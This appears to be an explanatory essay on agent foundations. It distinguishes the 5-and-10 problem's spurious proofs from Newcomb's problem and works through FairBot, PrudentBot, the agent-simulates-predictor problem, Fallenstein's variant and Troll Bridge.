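In Newcomb's problem, an unguarded proof searcher can lose a million dollars through the same kind of spurious proof that makes it take the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. A poor result may therefore have nothing to do with the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, so anyone repairing an agent first has to find out which difficulty caused it. The history of the two problems makes this harder.

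### A shared literature

The same people worked on both problems with the same programs. Slepnev used Newcomb's problem to introduce his proof-searching agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, and in his *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a similar agent takes the worse payoff with no predictor involved. The wiki entry *5-and-10* presents one informal version of the problem as a difficulty for "certain types of UDT-like decision theories", and UDT is best known for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev's slides in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* open with the question "Would you like some chocolate?", solve it in a deliberately overcomplicated way, and then extend the method to further problems. A reader who meets the easy choice as a step towards harder ones could well mistake it for a simplified version of them.

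The comments beneath *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* mix the problems more directly. One reader illustrates the danger of spurious proofs with Newcomb's problem instead of a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Another comment separates "fair" problems, where the link from action to payoff is easy to prove, from slightly "unfair" ones. This division is useful for building proof-based agents, but it puts the 5-and-10 problem and the ordinary Newcomb's problem in the same category.

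The overlap is documented, but its effect on readers is an inference. Another likely cause of confusion, also inferred, is that both problems involve a prediction of the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses its forecast to decide what goes into the opaque box. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent makes the prediction itself, and the $10 bill stays on the table whatever the agent has proved, so the prediction can do harm only through the agent's reasoning. Describing both problems as cases of "a predictable agent" leaves out this difference.

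Both problems also raise the question of what would happen if an agent whose choice is already fixed chose differently. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to formalise choosing at all for an agent that is part of the universe, and Soares and Fallenstein want a single account of logically impossible suppositions for all such agents. For Newcomb's problem, that account has to settle whether the forecast would also have been different, but for the 5-and-10 problem it only has to give the answer everyone already accepts.

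### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Löb's theorem may be the most misleading link between the two problems, because it explains both the bad choice of the $5 and a good outcome in a relative of Newcomb's problem. In the forum post *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev (writing as Cousin it) described a program that searches for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. If it finds none, it does the same for 2, then 3, and returns 0 if every search fails. He argued that the program returns 1, because a proof that it returns 1 would make it do so. The post's second puzzle turns a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma into code. The two programs in that puzzle may be very different, so they cannot simply identify each other as copies.

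Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Fallenstein, develop this idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They credit Slepnev with the first proof of their main result. They analyse FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Suppose two FairBots with different code play each other. Let F be "the first cooperates" and G be "the second cooperates".

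1. If F is provable, the second program finds a proof and cooperates, so G is true.
2. If G is provable, the first program finds a proof and cooperates, so F is true.
3. If "F and G" is provable, F and G are each provable, so both are true.
4. The formal system can verify this, so by Löb's theorem "F and G" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code as "analogous to Newcomb's problem". FairBot plays the role of the predictor because its action depends on what it can prove about the other program, and neither program's action has to physically affect the other's.

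Löb's theorem alone does not cause the agent to take the $5. In both cases, proving a sentence makes it true, but "F and G" describes only what the two programs actually do, while the sentence that leads an agent to take the $5 also assigns a payoff to the $10 it leaves.

Cooperation between programs does not require Löb's theorem either. A program can cooperate with exact copies of its own code and defect against all others, though it then defects even against a copy that differs only in formatting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes another program that runs its opponent's code and responds to the result. With some small probability it acts without running the code, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. These programs face a Newcomb-like problem but do not search for proofs.

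### The "basically CDT" exchange

In one forum discussion, somebody judges a solution to the 5-and-10 problem by what it does on other problems. Like *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has the agent evaluate altered copies of itself, each of which simply takes one of the actions. The agent passes these copies to the world program as an input.

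A commenter agreed that this worked but objected that "it's basically CDT", since setting the act by hand is a causal intervention, and so it might fail on problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. The commenter's examples included the absent-minded driver, who has to turn off at the second of two identical intersections. The author replied that the goal "wasn't to solve actually hard decisions" but to find a formalism that could handle even very simple decisions involving proofs about oneself, and suggested that the altered copies might be used with any decision theory.

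A CDT agent takes the $10, so the objection does not count against the proposal as a solution to the 5-and-10 problem. For Newcomb's problem, the author's suggestion seems right. The agent takes one box if whoever writes the world program uses the altered copy for both the forecast and the act, and takes both boxes if they use it only for the act.

An update to the post describes a case in which the proposal does worse. The agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the other player cooperate. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, works roughly this way. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and, in a stronger formal system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the agent's altered copy for "cooperate", because that copy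 cooperates with everyone and so fails the second condition. It also defects against the copy that always defects. The agent therefore expects defection whatever it does, and defects, whereas two PrudentBots would have cooperated with each other.

The author accepts this result, which follows from treating an agent that chooses to cooperate like one that was bound to cooperate all along. The difference between these two agents doesn't affect the payoff in the 5-and-10 problem, but PrudentBot responds to it.

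### Four tests

To find out which difficulty a case contains, we can ask four questions:

1. If we remove every predictor and every copy of the agent, does the difficulty remain?
2. If we take away the agent's self-model, does it remain?
3. Do outside observers agree on the best act?
4. Does the payoff depend on anything about the agent besides its act?

EDT and CDT agree about Newcomb's problem if a coin toss, instead of a predictor, determines whether the opaque box is filled. Both theories then value taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. The 5-and-10 problem is difficult even though it has no predictor or copy of the agent.

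For this test, we also have to remove hidden causes that link the act to the outcome, because a Newcomblike problem can lack a predictor. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines the class as cases in which the choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the act's direct physical consequences. The 5-and-10 problem is not among the ten it lists. One of the ten involves a parasite that may make infected people enjoy petting cats, so someone who wants to pet a healthy kitten has to ask whether the wish is a sign of infection.

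Without the agent's self-model, the 5-and-10 problem is no longer difficult, but EDT and CDT still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

We can tell whether a lower payoff is plainly a mistake by whether observers agree that it is, but their agreement is a less reliable guide to the cause. In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem where taking both boxes costs the agent $500, everyone recommends taking one box, but the unguarded searcher takes both because it finds a spurious proof, which is the same failure as in the 5-and-10 problem.

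In the 5-and-10 problem, the payoff depends only on the act, but in Newcomb's problem it also depends on the procedure that the predictor examined. The difference shows if an agent's hand slips just as it chooses. An agent that meant to take the $5 but picks up the $10 has $10. A habitual two-boxer that accidentally picks up only the opaque box probably finds it empty, although a habitual one-boxer would have got a million dollars by the same movement.

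The table applies the four questions to some harder cases. In the last two, a condition in the world program checks the agent's reasoning, and this check counts as a predictor.

| Case | Remains without predictors? | Remains without a self-model? | Do observers agree? | Payoff depends on more than the act? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible predictor | No | Yes | No | Yes | Newcomb's |
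| Transparent boxes or announced forecast | No | Yes | No | Yes | Newcomb's, and also the 5-and-10 difficulty if the agent becomes certain of its act |
| Agent simulates predictor | No | Yes | No | Yes | Newcomb's, and also the 5-and-10 difficulty if the agent can prove the forecast correct |
| Fallenstein's variant | No | No | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Troll Bridge | No | No | Not entirely | Yes | Both |

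### An infallible predictor

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, the agent cannot end up with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so two cells of the payoff table become impossible. This resembles the 5-and-10 problem, where an agent that is sure to take the $5 has to suppose something impossible to evaluate taking the $10. But an infallible predictor rules out only certain combinations of act and forecast, so an undecided agent can still perform either act.

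EDT's calculation therefore works as before, and both acts still have defined values. A causal decision theorist still treats the box's contents as fixed and recommends taking both boxes, so the two theories still disagree.

The fourth test needs care here because every one-boxer gets a million dollars and every two-boxer gets $1,000, so their winnings alone would suggest that only the act matters. The slip of the hand still shows the difference if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, because the copy reproduces everything the program does but not a fault in the agent's hardware.

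### Transparent boxes and announced forecasts

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. According to Arbital, the predictor puts the million in one box if and only if it predicts the agent would take only that box after seeing the money there.

Suppose the agent sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same if it gives both acts positive probability, because it already knows what the box contains and its act provides no further evidence about that. A UDT agent compares policies instead. A reliable predictor supplies the million if the agent's policy is to take one box on seeing it, but leaves the box empty if the policy is to take both, in which case the agent gets at most $1,000. The UDT agent therefore adopts the policy of taking one box.

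Observers disagree about the transparent version too. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the one-boxers' greater winnings as a point in favour of one-boxing. Schwarz thinks that taking both boxes is rational in the ordinary problem, even though two-boxers usually end up poorer. The transparent version therefore raises the same difficulty as the ordinary one, although EDT now recommends taking both boxes instead of one.

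If the predictor is infallible, the other difficulty also arises, because an agent that sees a full box can infer that it will take only that box. "I take both" then has probability zero, so EDT's formula for that action is undefined, and any material implication with "I take both" as its antecedent is true. An empty box is less informative, because the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full one.

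If the predictor announces what the agent will do, and the agent is certain that the announcement is true, the agent always knows its own act in advance. An announcement that is right only 90 percent of the time leaves both acts possible, and then only the difficulty in Newcomb's problem remains.

If we add the predictor's announcement to the axioms of the agent's formal system, the chicken rule makes the announcement false, whichever choice it names. If the announcement is "the agent takes both boxes", the system proves that the agent does not take one box, and the agent responds by taking one. If it is "the agent takes one box", the system proves that the agent does not take both, and the agent responds by taking both.

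### An agent that can compute the forecast

Some agents can work out the predictor's forecast without being told. Slepnev posed a problem about such agents in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor", and it seems to show that extra computing power can hurt an agent. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of the problem.

In the first case, the agent does badly. The predictor searches for proofs in set theory, up to some length N, about what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes only that box. The agent uses arithmetic, which has weaker axioms than set theory, but it can search proofs of any length. It looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

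1. The predictor's search is finite, so arithmetic can follow it to the end and prove what the forecast is.
2. If the forecast is one box, arithmetic proves that taking both pays $1,001,000. The agent tries that payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, arithmetic proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds nothing better. The agent again takes both.
4. Set theory has a short proof of all this, so the predictor forecasts both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

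The second version swaps the proof systems. The predictor searches proofs in arithmetic with no length limit, and the agent searches proofs in set theory only up to length N. The agent can no longer follow the predictor's search step by step. But set theory can prove that arithmetic is sound, so the agent can show that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent concludes that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

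The weaker search helps because the agent learns only how the forecast depends on its action, whereas in the first version it learns the forecast itself and then holds it fixed, much as an agent using causal decision theory would. The payoff also depends on how easily the predictor can analyse the agent. A program that simply returns "one box" gets the million in the first version, because the predictor can immediately prove what it does.

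In the first version, the agent proves from the empty box that one-boxing would pay nothing. This differs from the usual spurious counterfactual, which the agent would derive from a proof that it takes both boxes. A commenter on the post points out that the agent's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right here. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves a payoff of $0 for one-boxing without also proving $1,000,000, since one might have expected it to prove both or neither. If the agent could prove the forecast correct, it could also prove from a forecast of two-boxing that it does not take one box. It could then prove any payoff for one-boxing, and would face the 5-and-10 problem as well.

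### Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem

In Fallenstein's variant, described earlier, the $10 bill is worth nothing if the agent's formal system proves that the agent will not take it, so modal UDT takes the $5.

The proof condition acts as a forecast, since it makes the $10 bill worthless if the agent provably avoids it. Without the condition, this is the ordinary problem, which modal UDT solves. The agent's model of itself matters just as much. A causal agent that can deduce nothing about itself might assign a fixed probability r to the condition being met. It would then value the $10 bill at 10(1 − r) dollars and take it whenever r was below one half.

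Yet nobody has a good argument for taking the $5. If modal UDT's formal system is sound, it never proves that the agent will avoid the $10, so the bill the agent leaves is worth $10. Taking the $10 is better if we hold this fact fixed. It is also better if we let whether the system proves this vary with the agent's choice, because a sound system cannot prove that an agent avoids a bill the agent takes. EDT and CDT therefore agree here. The payoff rule is Newcomb-like, but the agent makes the error from the 5-and-10 problem.

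### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, also mixes the two problems. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as a contradiction in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a version with payoffs closer to the two bills. Action 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that it pays 10. If the agent takes action 1, arithmetic has such a proof and can verify that the agent acts on it. Arithmetic then proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So the agent can prove that if it takes action 1, it gets 0.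 It takes the 5, although arithmetic is presumably consistent and action 1 would have paid 10.

An agent that acts only on proof has some excuse for avoiding a bridge it cannot prove safe. Demski therefore gives a version with probabilities. The agent compares expected payoffs, but a chicken rule makes it cross at once if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

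1. Suppose C is provable. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so it values crossing at −10 and staying off at 0.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, the expected payoffs cannot be the reason, so the chicken rule must have made it cross.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, so C is true.
4. C is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

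The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. A learning agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

The difficulty disappears if we remove the troll. It also disappears for an agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning about itself, since such an agent keeps crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion because a hidden fault both inclines the agent to cross and causes the harm, which makes the case partly Newcomb-like. It also resembles the 5-and-10 problem in that crossing indicates a fault only because a proof about crossing keeps the healthy agent off the bridge.

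Some readers think the agent is right. One commenter considers it sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved itself consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski answers with the example of a chess player considering a strange move, who has to work out where the move leads before she can call it insane. If she presumes from the start that only a mad player would make it, she may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. Demski admits that this principle would not get the agent across the bridge. But it does count against the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, and without that certainty, refusing to cross is hard to defend when the possible loss is tiny.

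Removing the chicken rule would block this proof but allow the ordinary spurious proofs again. Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals, but calls the Troll Bridge problem "real and concerning" because EDT agents behave foolishly in it.
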